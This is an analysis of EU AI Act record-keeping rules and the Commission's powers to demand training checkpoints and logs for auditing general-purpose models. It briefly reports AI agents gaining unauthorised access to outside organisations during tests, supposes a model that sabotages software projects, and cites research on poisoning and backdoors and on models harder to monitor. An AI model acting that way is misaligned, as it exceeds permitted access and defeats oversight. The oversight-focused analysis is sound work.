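Mistral AI is French, so it needs no representative under Article 54, but it has signed the whole Code and has to keep old versions under Measure 1.1. xAI is American and signed only the safety and security chapter, so it has made no commitment under Measure 1.1. Its representative must still keep a copy of the Annex XI documentation for any model xAI places on the EU market. An EU company that hasn't signed the Code has neither duty. It still has to comply with Article 53, and a cautious lawyer would probably advise keeping the documentation for ten years,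 though no provision requires it.

Open-source models without systemic risk are exempt from Article 54, as they are from the documentation duty.

The two main rules also differ in which versions they cover. Measure 1.1 covers previous versions and sets no period for the last version, which no later one replaces. Article 54 refers to "a copy" of the documentation and doesn't mention earlier versions, so a representative could plausibly replace its copy with each update from the provider. For a non-EU signatory, the provider's old versions and the representative's current copy form a complete history. An EU signatory has to rely, for the last version, on the general commitment in Measure 1.3 to retain the documentation as evidence, which has no time limit.

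A representative must end its mandate if it has reason to think that the provider is breaching the Act, and must immediately tell the AI Office why. Article 54 also has no rule on what happens to the representative's copy of the documentation after that, even though the authorities may then want to read it.

### Why the starting date matters

The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver and Bommasani, March 2025) proposed that signatories keep previous versions until ten years after the model is withdrawn from the market. The final text of July 2025 shortened this to ten years after the model is placed on the market. This makes the end date earlier by the length of time the model was on the market. For the example model, it moves from 1 March 2040 to 1 March 2036.

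The final wording uses the same starting point as Article 54, which may be why it changed. A release date is also easier to establish than the date a model leaves the market. The provider knows the release date and enters it in the Model Documentation Form, but it is hard to say when a model has left the market if anyone can download the weights and pass them on.

The drawback is that the duty to keep documentation can end early relative to how long the model is used. Suppose the provider of the example model trains it further and revises the documentation on 1 February 2030. It then has to keep the replaced version for only six years and one month. The update probably doesn't restart the ten-year period, because the European Commission treats all later development by the same provider as part of the same model. If a model stayed on sale for twelve years, its provider could discard the original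 description of the training while still selling the model, which the March draft would not have allowed.

Providers have to keep documentation for older models for even less time. Article 111(3) of the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) gives providers until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into compliance. If a provider released a model in June 2024 and finishes the documentation at the deadline, the ten years end in June 2034, less than seven years after the documentation was finished.

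The March draft also had one form for all models, with extra fields for those with systemic risk. One of the extra fields was for "model adaptations, including alignment and fine-tuning", so it came under the same retention rule as the rest of the form. The final Code moved the systemic-risk items to Measure 10.1, which covers fine-tuning only as a safety mitigation. A description of other fine-tuning now has a retention period only if the signatory put it in the Model Documentation Form.

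### What providers may throw away

These rules don't require providers to keep the material an auditor needs to replay a training run or find out when a behaviour appeared. Providers don't have to keep the released weights, intermediate checkpoints, full training states, datasets, data order, code or training logs, only what they wrote about some of these. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which sets out the procedure for evaluating models and fining providers, doesn't require them to keep training records either, although it gives the Commission five years to impose a fine.

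The systemic-risk rules come closest to requiring raw records, but only records of evaluations. Under Measure 7.3 in the safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, the AI Office can ask for many more samples of test inputs and outputs than the Model Report contains. This gives companies a reason to keep their evaluation transcripts, but Measure 7.3 sets no retention period, and a company that had deleted its transcripts could try to rerun the evaluation on the released model.

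Measure 10.1 is also unclear about whether the ten-year period covers records of key decisions. The sentence about ten years comes directly after the list of four descriptions, while the commitment to keep track of key decisions comes in a separate paragraph after that. If the ten years apply only to the list, a company has no fixed period for keeping its notes on, say, why it continued training after a worrying test result. The word "documentation" is broad enough to include such notes, but the order of the paragraphs favours the narrower reading.

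The Act requires deletion in one case. Article 4a, added by the Digital Omnibus, lets providers process sensitive personal data, such as data about ethnicity or health, when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They must delete the data once they have corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first. A provider that fine-tuned a model on such data could not later give an auditor the complete dataset for a re-run, but it would still have a record of why it needed the data.

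The Omnibus also added Article 75a(6), which lets the AI Office order a company to keep all data and documents that the Office considers necessary for assessing compliance. This power applies only to the AI systems that the Office supervises, such as a chatbot from the company that developed its underlying model. It is debatable whether an order about the chatbot could extend to the model's training records. Even if it could, it would not recover any checkpoint the company had already deleted.

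### Could Measure 1.3 cover the underlying records?

Measure 1.3 is the best basis in the Code for arguing that signatories must keep more than the form. It commits them to control the documented information for quality and integrity, retain it "as evidence of compliance", and protect it from unintended alterations. It also encourages them to follow established protocols and technical standards in controlling the quality and security of "the information and records".

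A broad reading could be based on the word "evidence". If a provider writes in the form that training took 2.8 × 10²⁵ operations but doesn't keep the cluster's usage logs, the number is only the provider's own statement, and nobody can check its quality years later. On this reading, the separate mention of "records" would refer to the material supporting such statements.

The narrow reading is more convincing. The firm commitment concerns "documented information", and Measure 1.1 defines the Model Documentation as the information referred to in the form. The word "records" appears only in the sentence that encourages signatories to follow standards, which was already in the March draft. Measure 1.3 doesn't mention checkpoints, datasets or logs, and it sets no separate retention period. A completed form of about 3,000 words takes up roughly 20 kilobytes, while one full training state for a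 model with 100 billion weights takes up about a terabyte, or 50 million times as much. If the drafters had meant to require storage on that scale, they would surely have written it down.

A sensible provider may still keep the usage logs behind its compute figure, because they would help it answer questions. This practical reason is much weaker for a checkpoint from the middle of pre-training, because the checkpoint doesn't support any particular entry in the form.

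Measure 1.3 gives the documentation itself limited protection against tampering. It covers unintended alterations, such as a colleague overwriting a file, and doesn't require hashes or outside storage. A provider that deliberately rewrote an old description would breach its commitment to integrity, but an auditor would need another copy to prove it. The representative's copy could serve this purpose, but Article 54 requires only that the representative be established in the EU, so the representative might be the provider's own subsidiary.

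### Deletion under the Code

The Code treats deletion as a normal outcome for a model. Under Commitment 6, signatories protect a systemic-risk model against theft and unauthorised access until they publish its parameters or the parameters have been "securely deleted". It sets no minimum time before deletion and doesn't require signatories to tell the AI Office about a deletion or record which checkpoints they destroyed.

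The provider doesn't have to keep the weights of either the finished model or its intermediate checkpoints. The provider of the example model could withdraw it on 1 March 2030 and securely delete every copy of the weights the next day. It would have to keep a description of the model for the following six years, but nobody could run the model. An investigator in 2033 could read the reported evaluation scores but couldn't repeat the tests or compare the model with its successor.

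If the form contained a hash of the model's files, the investigator could use it to verify a copy found elsewhere, such as on a customer's server. If the model had been available only over the internet, the form might contain just the address of a service that no longer exists.

Commitment 6 doesn't require anyone to delete anything, and a company may have good reasons to keep old weights, such as research or defending against a lawsuit. But protecting them is expensive, which gives the company a reason to delete them, and the Code doesn't require it to keep them.

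### The rules for high-risk AI systems

The Act's retention rules for high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, are separate from those for general-purpose models and clearer. Under Article 18, the provider itself must keep its documentation for ten years after placing the system on the market or putting it into service, wherever the provider is based. Artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 18* lists the technical documentation, the documentation of the quality management system, the papers of any outside body that assessed the system, and the declaration that it conforms to EU law. The duty starts in December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others.

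Each member state must also decide how the documentation remains available if a provider or representative based there goes bankrupt or closes. Articles 53 and 54 contain no equivalent rule, although providers of general-purpose models can also fail.

The two retention periods start with different releases, so they can end years apart. If a company launches a recruitment tool built on the example model in January 2029, it has to keep the tool's documentation until January 2039, but the model's provider can delete the model's documentation in March 2036. For almost three years after that, an authority investigating the tool might have only the information about the model that the tool's maker had kept.

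Logs must also be kept for high-risk systems, and these might seem to be what a trajectory audit needs. Under the rule in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically generated logs*, providers must keep any logs they control for at least six months. Companies that use the systems have the same duty under Article 26(6), as Osborne Clarke's marked-up text shows.

But these logs record what a system does in operation. According to the European Commission's *Article 12* page, they must support monitoring after release and help identify situations in which the system may present a risk. For remote biometric identification, such as facial recognition in public places, they must contain at least the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input data that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. Neither Article 12 nor Article 19 covers training logs, which are written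 before the system exists and record the loss curve, the order of the training examples and restarts after crashes.

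## Which audit questions can the required documents answer, and which can they not?

An auditor who has only the documents EU law requires can check whether a provider's compute figures are plausible and learn why the provider made its main design choices. The documents are not enough to confirm that the training run went as described, determine when a behaviour emerged, or establish whether someone changed the data partway through.

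*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) describes what a provider would have to hand over for an outsider to verify a training run. This "training transcript" consists of the training data in order, the settings needed to reproduce the run (including the random seeds), and the series of checkpoints. Under the EU rules, the auditor gets a description of the data, a description of some of the settings, and no checkpoints.

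### Record by record

This table compares the records of a training run with the nearest requirement in *Annex XI* or the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. "The form" is the Code's Model Documentation Form.

| Record | What an auditor uses it for | Nearest EU requirement | What the requirement supplies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intermediate weights | Testing earlier versions of the model; replay | The Code's register of stored weights, for systemic-risk models | Nothing, beyond a list of copies that still exist |
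| Optimizer state | Resuming training exactly | The form's account of the training process | Nothing, though the account may name the optimizer |
| Data order | Replay; linking a change in the model to the data just before it | The form's account of the main training stages | Nothing more detailed than the order of the stages |
| Exact dataset | Replay; attribution; checking for tampering | Point 2(c) of Annex XI; the public summary | A description |
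| Run configuration and seeds | Replay | Point 2(b) | A description of key choices, nothing on seeds |
| Loss and gradient logs | Finding jumps, restarts and skipped steps | "Other relevant details" in point 2(d) | Nothing specific, and the form has no field for them |
| Evaluations during training | Dating a behaviour | The Code's trigger-point tests, for systemic-risk models | A description with results; nothing for other models |
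| Compute figures | Checking the size of the run | Points 2(d) and 2(e) | The totals, usually rounded, without the usage logs behind them |
| Design rationale | Learning what the developers intended | Point 2(b); the form's item on decision rationale | The record itself, usually short |

The auditor receives only the compute totals and the design rationale as actual records. For everything else, the auditor gets a description or nothing. A partial set of records is of little use for replay because, as Su and colleagues explain, only the hardware may differ from the original run.

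Providers may release more than the Act requires. EPFL's *Apertus* reports that the developers of the Swiss open model Apertus released its training source code and intermediate checkpoints, along with their documentation. An auditor can therefore test earlier versions of the model, which none of the documents required by the EU would make possible.

### A hypothetical run

Suppose a provider trains a language model with 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations on 1.5 × 10¹³ tokens, in a million equal batches of 15 million tokens. By the rule of thumb that training takes six operations per weight per token, the model has about 270 billion weights. Its training compute is above the threshold for systemic risk. The provider fills in the form truthfully and reports the total operations and tokens to two significant figures.

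Because of rounding, a reported 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations can stand for anything between 2.35 × 10²⁵ and 2.45 × 10²⁵. The true total could exceed the reported one by about 5 × 10²³ operations, which is five times the European Commission's indicative mark of 10²³ for a general-purpose model. The true token count could likewise exceed the reported one by about 5 × 10¹¹. The provider could add a whole stage of training on 20,000 batches, or 300 billion tokens, without changing either reported figure.

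The form requires "at least" two significant figures, so a provider may report more, but extra digits would help only if the provider had measured that precisely. The European Commission accepts a 30% error for the legal thresholds, which here would be 7.2 × 10²⁴ operations, or 14 times the gap from rounding.

Even exact totals wouldn't reveal a substitution, because a provider can replace documents with others of the same length. A few documents can matter. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that 250 malicious documents, about 420,000 tokens, were enough to give models of up to 13 billion weights a hidden flaw. Those tokens are less than a millionth of the number that rounding can hide, though the hypothetical model is about 20 times as large as the largest one tested.

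The form also has no item for the order of the batches, so the provider would fill it in the same way whatever the order was. Most orders would probably produce models with similar average scores, but some would produce models that differ in ways that matter.

*Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025) trained six models with a billion weights each on 100 billion tokens. The same kinds of text, including book passages, biographies and test questions, were added to each model's training data, but at different stages of the run. The model that received the additions only in the first quarter of training had not memorised them by the end. The model that received them only in the last quarter memorised more of them than one that received them throughout. If the additions had been private medical details, only some of these models could have repeated them to users, but the form would look practically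 the same for all six.

Earlier, Biderman and colleagues found that a passage's position in the training order made little difference to whether Pythia memorised it. Wei and colleagues probably reached a different result because they inserted up to 256 copies of a text into only one part of the run, whereas Biderman and colleagues studied ordinary training text.

### Was the declared compute plausible?

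The documents are most useful for this question, because the provider has to report several figures that constrain one another. Suppose the provider of the hypothetical model also reports 70 wall-clock days, 7 × 10⁵ hardware days on NVIDIA H100 chips and 2.0 × 10⁴ megawatt-hours of energy. The auditor can make four checks:

- Weights and tokens: 6 × 2.7 × 10¹¹ × 1.5 × 10¹³ is about 2.4 × 10²⁵, which matches the reported total.
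- Hardware: an H100 can do at most 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, the figure the European Commission (2025) uses in a worked example. Over 7 × 10⁵ days of 86,400 seconds, the reported total implies that the chips achieved 40% of their peak. The Commission assumes 50% in its examples, so 40% is believable.
- Size of the cluster: 7 × 10⁵ hardware days in 70 days means 10,000 chips running at once. The auditor can find out whether the provider had access to that many.
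- Energy: the total works out at about 1.2 kilowatts per chip, including cooling and other equipment. The auditor can compare this with the chip's rated power.

These checks can expose a large error. If the provider had reported 2 × 10⁵ hardware days, the chips would have had to run at 140% of their maximum speed. But the checks are too coarse to catch the 20,000 extra batches, which would raise the implied utilisation only from 40% to 41%. Rounding the hardware days to one significant figure creates more uncertainty than that.

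Agreement between two figures is evidence only if the provider obtained them separately. If the provider calculated the number of operations from the weights and tokens, the first check is bound to succeed. If it also estimated its energy use from that figure, the energy check is circular too. The auditor can use the form's items on measurement methods to see which figures are independent.

The first check can also fail for an honest provider. One of the European Commission's examples is a language model with 2.6 billion weights, trained on 61 billion tokens with 164 passes through the data. That is about 10 trillion tokens in total, which took about 1.5 × 10²³ operations to process. If a provider entered the size of the dataset as its number of data points, an auditor who used that number would get an operation count more than 150 times too low. The auditor also needs the number of passes.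 The form's example of a training description includes it, but the form has no separate item for it.

Models that use only some of their weights for each token cause the opposite problem. The form has an item for the total number of weights, but the rule of thumb assumes that a model uses all of them for each token. If the hypothetical model had a trillion weights and used 270 billion of them for each token, the auditor would calculate 9 × 10²⁵ operations, nearly four times the true number. The provider might mention the number of weights used per token in its design specifications, but no item specifically requires it.

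Even when every check succeeds, the auditor knows only that the figures are consistent with each other. A dishonest provider could invent a total and then calculate hardware days and energy use to match it. To confirm the total, the auditor would need evidence from outside the form, such as the cluster's usage logs or the electricity bills.

### Did the run follow the declared recipe?

The documents describe the training recipe, at least in outline, and an auditor with the finished model's weights can check some of it. The auditor can count the parameters and confirm the architecture, but can't determine the learning-rate schedule or whether engineers abandoned part of the run and restarted from an earlier checkpoint.

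An auditor who also had a record of the data order could test whether the model came from the declared run. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test for this that needs no checkpoints. The test is meant for developers who suspect that someone else is using their model without permission.

The test works because models tend to remember recent training examples better than early ones. The auditor measures how much probability the finished model gives to each example in a sample of the training data, then calculates the rank correlation between those probabilities and the examples' positions in the run. If the developer shuffled the data randomly and the model came from a different run, any correlation is due to chance, and the auditor can calculate how unlikely a correlation at least that strong would be.

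Kuditipudi and colleagues tried this on more than 40 fine-tuned versions of Pythia and OLMo models, using the original models' data order. In all but six cases, the probability of getting such a strong correlation by chance was around one in 100 million or lower. So the test usually still works after further training.

A positive result links the model to the run but doesn't confirm every detail of the recipe, such as the learning rate or the absence of extra data. The auditor also has to know that the training order is genuine, because a dishonest provider could sort its documents by the probability the finished model gives them and claim it trained on them in that order.

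Choi and colleagues propose a safeguard against a provider inventing the order of its training data. The provider hashes every training document, combines the hashes with a random number, and hashes the result to get the seed that shuffles the data. Changing a single character in one document produces a different seed and a completely different order, so the provider can't quietly swap the dataset and keep the order. An auditor with only the form can't use this safeguard or the test.

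A fuller check of the recipe requires replay, and the provider has to start gathering evidence for that during training rather than when it fills in the form at release. In the protocol of Nguyen and colleagues, the trainer records a hash of the checkpoints after each pass through the data, then learns which segments the auditor will check and can delete the rest. The hypothetical provider goes through its data only once, so it would have to record hashes more than once per pass.

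### When did a harmful tendency appear?

Suppose researchers find, two years after release, that the hypothetical model sabotages certain software projects. The provider's documents can help auditors determine when this tendency emerged only if the provider happened to test for it during training.

If the provider signed the Code's safety chapter, the file includes the results of its trigger-point tests. A clean result at batch 500,000 and a bad one at the end would show that the change happened somewhere in the last 7.5 trillion tokens. If the provider had never tested for sabotage, the file would contain no sabotage score. The auditor can design a new test, but can run it only on versions of the model that still exist.

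The description of the training process can still suggest where a tendency came from. If the provider writes that it added a stage of reinforcement learning on coding tasks, and its previous model had neither that stage nor the tendency, the stage is an obvious candidate for the cause. To confirm this, the auditor would need checkpoints from before and after the stage.

Some behaviours appear and then disappear during training. Wei and colleagues found in their intermediate checkpoints that models had memorised some of the added texts and later forgotten them. An auditor who tested only the finished models and read the required documents could not discover this.

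### Was the data altered midway?

Developers often deliberately change their data during a run, as in mid-training. A provider would normally describe this as a separate stage, so the auditor would learn of it from the form. The form helps much less if the provider wants to hide a change, or if an employee or attacker made it without the provider's knowledge. The item on unsuitable sources at least shows whether the provider looked for problems.

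An auditor with a full training transcript can do considerably better. Choi and colleagues found that a model briefly overfits to the data it has just seen. For each checkpoint, the auditor compares the model's loss on the documents the provider says it used just before that checkpoint with its loss on documents kept out of training. If the provider really used those documents, the difference should be largest at that checkpoint. If it skipped or replaced many of them, the difference is smaller.

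They tried this on a training run of a 124-million-weight GPT-2, with a checkpoint every 1,000 steps. Sampling 1% of the training data was enough to distinguish an honest segment from one in which the trainer had left out 5% of the documents. They estimate that such tests use just 1.3% of the original training compute, because the auditor runs the model without retraining it.

Secretly added data is harder to find because the auditor doesn't know which documents to test. In the experiments, the memorisation test showed nothing unusual, but the weights had moved further than normal in the affected segment, and replaying that segment confirmed the addition. This worked when the trainer added 50% more text from the same source, or 5% from a different one.

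Choi and colleagues acknowledge that a modest amount of extra data in a few segments would escape both checks. They say their method can't yet detect copyright violations or planted backdoors (hidden behaviours that a trigger activates). The protocol also doesn't cover reinforcement learning. The missing records therefore matter a lot for detecting a large alteration, but even a complete transcript may not be enough to detect one as small as the 250 documents in the study by Souly and colleagues.

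### What the written documents do better

Written documents can explain what the developers were trying to do, which neither weights nor logs can show. Suppose the hypothetical model refuses to answer medical questions in Polish but answers them in English. An auditor could find out from the checkpoints that the refusals began in post-training, but not whether the provider introduced them by accident or deliberately, after finding dangerous errors in the Polish answers. A sentence in the decision rationale could settle this.

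Ojewale and colleagues similarly note that experiment-tracking software records settings, dataset versions and code in detail, but often not who approved a change, on what conditions and why. In one of their scenarios, a bank's chatbot recommends an unsuitable mortgage. The bank's investigators have to use tracking software, configuration files and emails to piece together which version was running, who approved it and within what limits.

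To avoid such gaps, Ojewale and colleagues want developers to keep dated records of approvals, exceptions and the reasons for them alongside the technical data. For pre-training, this would include the decision to start the run and any exception made for a particular data source. The form's item on decision rationale covers part of this, but the provider doesn't have to say who made each choice or when, and it can write the explanation after the results are known.

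The documents also contain statements that an auditor can test, sometimes without any training records. For example, if a provider writes that it removed a certain website from its data, but the model can recite long passages found only on that website, the provider should explain the contradiction. An auditor who replays the training run still needs written statements to compare it with. Checkpoints and logs can show that a provider trained on users' conversations, but the auditor needs the documents to check whether the provider said it wouldn't.

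### What Annex XI is for

Defenders of Annex XI can fairly reply that it is meant to support supervision and the firms that build on a model, and that trajectory audits are a different task. According to the recitals of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, the information should allow the authorities to fulfil their tasks under the Act, and downstream firms to integrate the model and meet their own obligations. On this view, the records are missing because Annex XI has a limited purpose, not because of a drafting error.

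The reply is convincing for downstream firms. A company that builds a recruitment tool needs to know the model's capabilities, limitations and input formats. It has no use for the optimizer's state at batch 500,000, and a provider would have good reason not to share it.

The reply is weaker for the AI Office, whose tasks include checking whether providers comply. Suppose a provider reports 8 × 10²⁴ operations, which is below the threshold for systemic risk. If that estimate is off by 30%, the true number could be 1.04 × 10²⁵, which is above the threshold. The AI Office could see from the form how the provider made its estimate, but might not be able to tell which side of the threshold the model is on. It probably could with the cluster's usage logs, which are ordinary supervisory evidence. The purpose of Annex XI therefore explains why checkpoints and optimizer states are missing better than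 it explains why usage logs are.

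## Can the Commission obtain checkpoints and logs that Annex XI does not list?

The European Commission can demand records that Annex XI doesn't mention, probably including training logs and, in some cases, checkpoints. But it has to need them for a purpose in the AI Act, and it can obtain only what the provider still has. Article 91 lets it request documents and information, and Article 92 lets it evaluate a model and demand access for the evaluation.

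### Requests for information

Under Article 91 of the AI Act, the Commission can request the documentation that providers draw up under Articles 53 and 55, and "any additional information" it needs to assess whether a provider complies with the Act. It doesn't have to suspect a breach. The Commission must state the legal basis and purpose of the request, specify the information it requires, set a deadline, and mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.

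The necessity condition requires the Commission to connect each record to a duty in the Act. This is easy for some logs. Suppose a provider trains a model for 80 days at a steady rate, using a total of 2.8 × 10²⁵ operations. The run crosses the systemic risk threshold of 10²⁵ operations after about 29 days, so the provider has to notify the Commission by day 43, more than five weeks before training ends. For computation, the Model Documentation Form gives only the total, so the Commission would need a dated log to find out whether the provider notified it in time.

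A request for the data order or the random seeds is harder to justify, because no duty in the Act depends on them directly. The Commission would need a specific reason, such as evidence that the provider's description of the training process was false.

The scientific panel, a group of independent experts who advise the AI Office, can also ask the Commission to send a request. At least a third of the panel's members must authorise this, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*.

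### Evaluations with access to the model

An evaluation has stricter conditions. The AI Office must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states. The European Commission's *Article 92* page lists two permitted purposes: assessing compliance when the information from Article 91 requests is insufficient, and investigating systemic risks at EU level, particularly after a formal alert from the scientific panel. The second purpose applies only to models with systemic risk, but the AI Office doesn't have to request information first.

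Article 92 mentions access through an API (a connection that lets outside software use the model) or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755, which the European Commission adopted on 20 July 2026, is much more specific. It has been in force since 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

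Under Article 2 of the Regulation, access can include the model's weights, its source code and the infrastructure that hosts it. Evaluators may also inspect and change the system's internal state while they interact with the model. Their access can match or exceed that of the provider's own employees. The Commission must specify the components it wants and set a deadline. It can also set minimum technical requirements, such as how quickly the model must respond. The provider may not impose restrictions that seriously hamper the evaluation.

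The Commission can appoint independent experts to do the work. Under Article 3, the Commission must consider whether an expert shares owners, staff or resources with any AI provider, and whether they had a contract with one during a period covering at least the previous 12 months. This matters for trajectory audits because people who know how to examine large training runs have often worked for, or with, the companies that carry them out. A recent contract doesn't automatically disqualify an expert. Experts have to declare their interests and protect confidential information, and the provider can object if it thinks they aren't independent.

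Under Article 4, the Commission normally selects experts through an open call and can keep a standing list of them. It can appoint members of the scientific panel directly.

The Commission will probably need outside help. According to the headline of a June 2026 Agence Europe report by Pisonero Hernández, 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff work on safety. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, describes the unit for models with systemic risk as small and the supply of qualified outside evaluators as even smaller.

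### Do these powers reach earlier versions of the model?

Article 2(4) of the Implementing Regulation requires the provider to give access to "all the elements of the general-purpose AI model concerned" that are needed for the evaluation. No court has decided whether this includes a checkpoint from the middle of training, and it could be argued either way.

The Commission's guidelines support including checkpoints because they treat everything from the large pre-training run onwards as the development of one model. On this view, a checkpoint from step 40,000 is the same model at an earlier stage. Under the rule on employee access, if the provider's researchers can load that checkpoint to study it, the Commission can ask to do the same. Providers must also assess systemic risks that may stem from a model's development, so evidence about that development is relevant to investigating those risks.

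On the other hand, an "element" of a model would normally be a part of it, such as its weights or its safety filter, and an old checkpoint is a different set of weights. The Regulation's examples all concern a model in operation. It mentions the infrastructure for hosting the model but not for training it. An implementing regulation also can't enlarge the power in the Act, and Article 92 provides for access only to "the general-purpose AI model concerned".

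The broader reading is somewhat more convincing for models with systemic risk, because the Commission's task there includes investigating where a risk comes from. But the Commission would still have to show that it needs the checkpoint. If it wants to know whether a released model can help with cyberattacks, it can test the released model. But suppose the provider reported a score of 12% on a test of hacking skills at step 50,000 and continued training because of that score. If the Commission suspects that the test was faulty, it needs the checkpoint from that step to repeat the test.

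The two powers would probably have to work together, since each suits different records:

| Record | Power that fits best | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Training logs and cluster usage logs | Article 91 | Connecting them to a duty in the Act |
| Run configuration and data order | Article 91 | The same, and no duty depends on them directly |
| Training dataset | Article 91 | A sample or a description may be enough |
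| Training code | Article 92 | "Source code" may mean only the code that runs the finished model |
| Surviving checkpoints | Article 92 | They may not count as elements of the model |
| Optimizer state | Article 92 | An evaluator needs it only to resume training |

The Commission could try to obtain checkpoints under Article 91 instead of Article 92, since a file of weights is information in the ordinary sense. A provider would reply that Article 92 sets its own conditions for access to a model, including consultation of the Board, and that the Commission can't avoid them by calling the weights information.

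Evaluators could access a checkpoint by running it on the provider's machines instead of receiving a copy, which would reduce the risk of theft. Replaying training would be more difficult because it would take thousands of chips, and the Regulation doesn't mention lending chips to evaluators.

### What happens if the records are gone

Articles 91 and 92 let the Commission demand records, but neither these articles nor the Implementing Regulation requires the provider to keep them. The ten-year rules cover only written documentation. If a provider deleted its checkpoints during training and says so when the Commission asks, its answer is complete and correct.

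Suppose a provider's storage system automatically deletes every checkpoint after 90 days. On 1 September, the Commission requests access to all surviving checkpoints from a particular run. The provider can't hand over the ones deleted in August, and it broke no rule by deleting them. But if it forgets to turn off automatic deletion and loses three more on 2 September, it has failed to provide access that it could have provided. The Commission can fine the provider for this even if the loss was unintentional, because Article 101 covers negligence as well as intent.

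The Commission has to specify what it wants in a request, so asking a company how it protects its models from theft doesn't stop the company from deleting training logs. Inviting the company to a structured dialogue, the informal discussion that can precede a request, doesn't stop it either.

It is less clear whether the Commission can fine a provider for deleting records in anticipation of a request, because Article 101 doesn't list this as a separate offence. But providers of models with systemic risk must document and report serious incidents, so destroying evidence of one might breach that duty. Missing evidence could also make it harder for a provider that doesn't follow the Code to show the Commission, as it must, that it complies in some other way.

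The Commission might be able to use interim measures to order a provider to preserve records. Article 5 of the Implementing Regulation lets it impose such measures, such as keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings. The list of measures is open, so it could include a ban on deleting records. However, the Commission would need initial evidence of an infringement, and the matter would have to be urgent because of a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. It would rarely have such evidence when preservation would help most.

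The Digital Omnibus's power to order data preservation covers only AI systems, so a provider could argue that lawmakers deliberately left out general-purpose models.

A provider could also falsely claim to have deleted a checkpoint. Article 101 makes this punishable as misleading information, but the Commission would have to find out. If the provider signed the Code's safety chapter, its register of stored weights might contradict the claim. Employees could also report it, and the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* describes a secure whistleblower tool for people who work with providers. If the Commission has closed a case on the basis of misleading information, Article 6 of the Implementing Regulation allows it to reopen the case.

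### Fines and time limits

The maximum fine is 3% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to the European Commission's *Article 101* page. The 3% limit therefore applies to any company with a turnover above €500 million. Christoph calculates that the maximum fine for Alphabet, Google's parent company, would exceed €9 billion.

An unofficial copy of *Article 101* lists four grounds for a fine:

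- The provider infringed the Act's relevant provisions.
- It failed to comply with an Article 91 request, or supplied incorrect, incomplete or misleading information.
- It failed to carry out a measure under Article 93, which lets the Commission require a provider to comply, reduce a risk, or restrict or withdraw the model.
- It failed to give access for an evaluation under Article 92.

The same maximum fine applies to all four. Article 101 doesn't set a lower maximum for unanswered requests and refused access, although Christoph gives one of 1% of turnover or €7.5 million. A provider therefore can't count on a smaller fine for withholding records than for the breach those records would reveal. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) advises providers to set up procedures for answering requests, including accuracy checks, because failing to answer properly can trigger enforcement by itself.

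Article 10 of the Implementing Regulation gives the Commission five years from the conduct in question to impose a fine. If the conduct continues, the five years start when it stops. Any step in the Commission's investigation, such as a request for information or an invitation to a structured dialogue, restarts the period. The total can't exceed ten years, though time when the Commission's decision is before the EU's Court of Justice doesn't count.

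Suppose a provider sells a model from March 2026 to March 2030 with inadequate documentation throughout. If the infringement ends when the model leaves the market, the Commission has until March 2035 to impose a fine. A request for information in March 2034 would extend this to March 2039, and further steps could extend it to March 2040 at most. But the provider could discard the documents in March 2036 under the ten-year rules, up to four years before the Commission's time to fine it runs out.

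### The first requests

Before its enforcement powers began in August 2026, the Commission depended on AI companies' cooperation. OpenAI offered it access to a new model that spring, while Anthropic was under pressure to do the same for Claude Mythos. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, quoted Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier as promising to obtain access to Mythos "if needed" once the powers took effect.

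Mätzler dates the Commission's first formal requests to 24 August. Some accounts give 1 September, which is when the Commission publicly stated that it had already sent them (The Star, *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers*, 2026). The requests were titled "Simple request for information". Providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their duties under Article 55.

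The requests covered safety as well as copyright. Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, told Euractiv that the Commission had also asked some developers of the most advanced models how they protect their models from theft, how much access they give outside evaluators, how they respond to safety recommendations from outsiders, and how they monitor the use of released models. Euractiv also reported that a company that doesn't answer faces a second request and then a fine.

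A spokesman told the news service MLex that the requests also concerned how the companies train their models. This is the closest any public account comes to mentioning training records, but it may refer only to the copyright questions about training data. No public account of the requests mentions checkpoints, data order or training logs.

### Questions to OpenAI and Anthropic

Later requests followed the break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face and a similar incident in which Anthropic's models gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during tests. Both companies had told the Commission before the incidents became public, according to a Reuters report on Euronext.

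OpenAI and Anthropic also handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office considered these insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report cited in Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026). In October, Virkkunen named both companies as recipients and said several Chinese firms had also received binding requests, according to Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026).

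The Commission's further questions to the two companies covered how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices, according to a Commission spokesperson's account summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). The Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor. The scientific panel had discussed the same problem at a special meeting on 9 October, according to the European Commission's page on the panel.

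The question about monitoring could eventually lead to training records. If a new model is harder to monitor than its predecessor, its developer could test checkpoints from different stages of training to find out when the change occurred and which stage caused it. A written answer might contain the developer's conclusion, but the Commission would need the checkpoints to verify it. Uuk also reports on an open letter in which civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers ask the EU to build the capacity to verify providers' claims, including those about compute and evaluation results.

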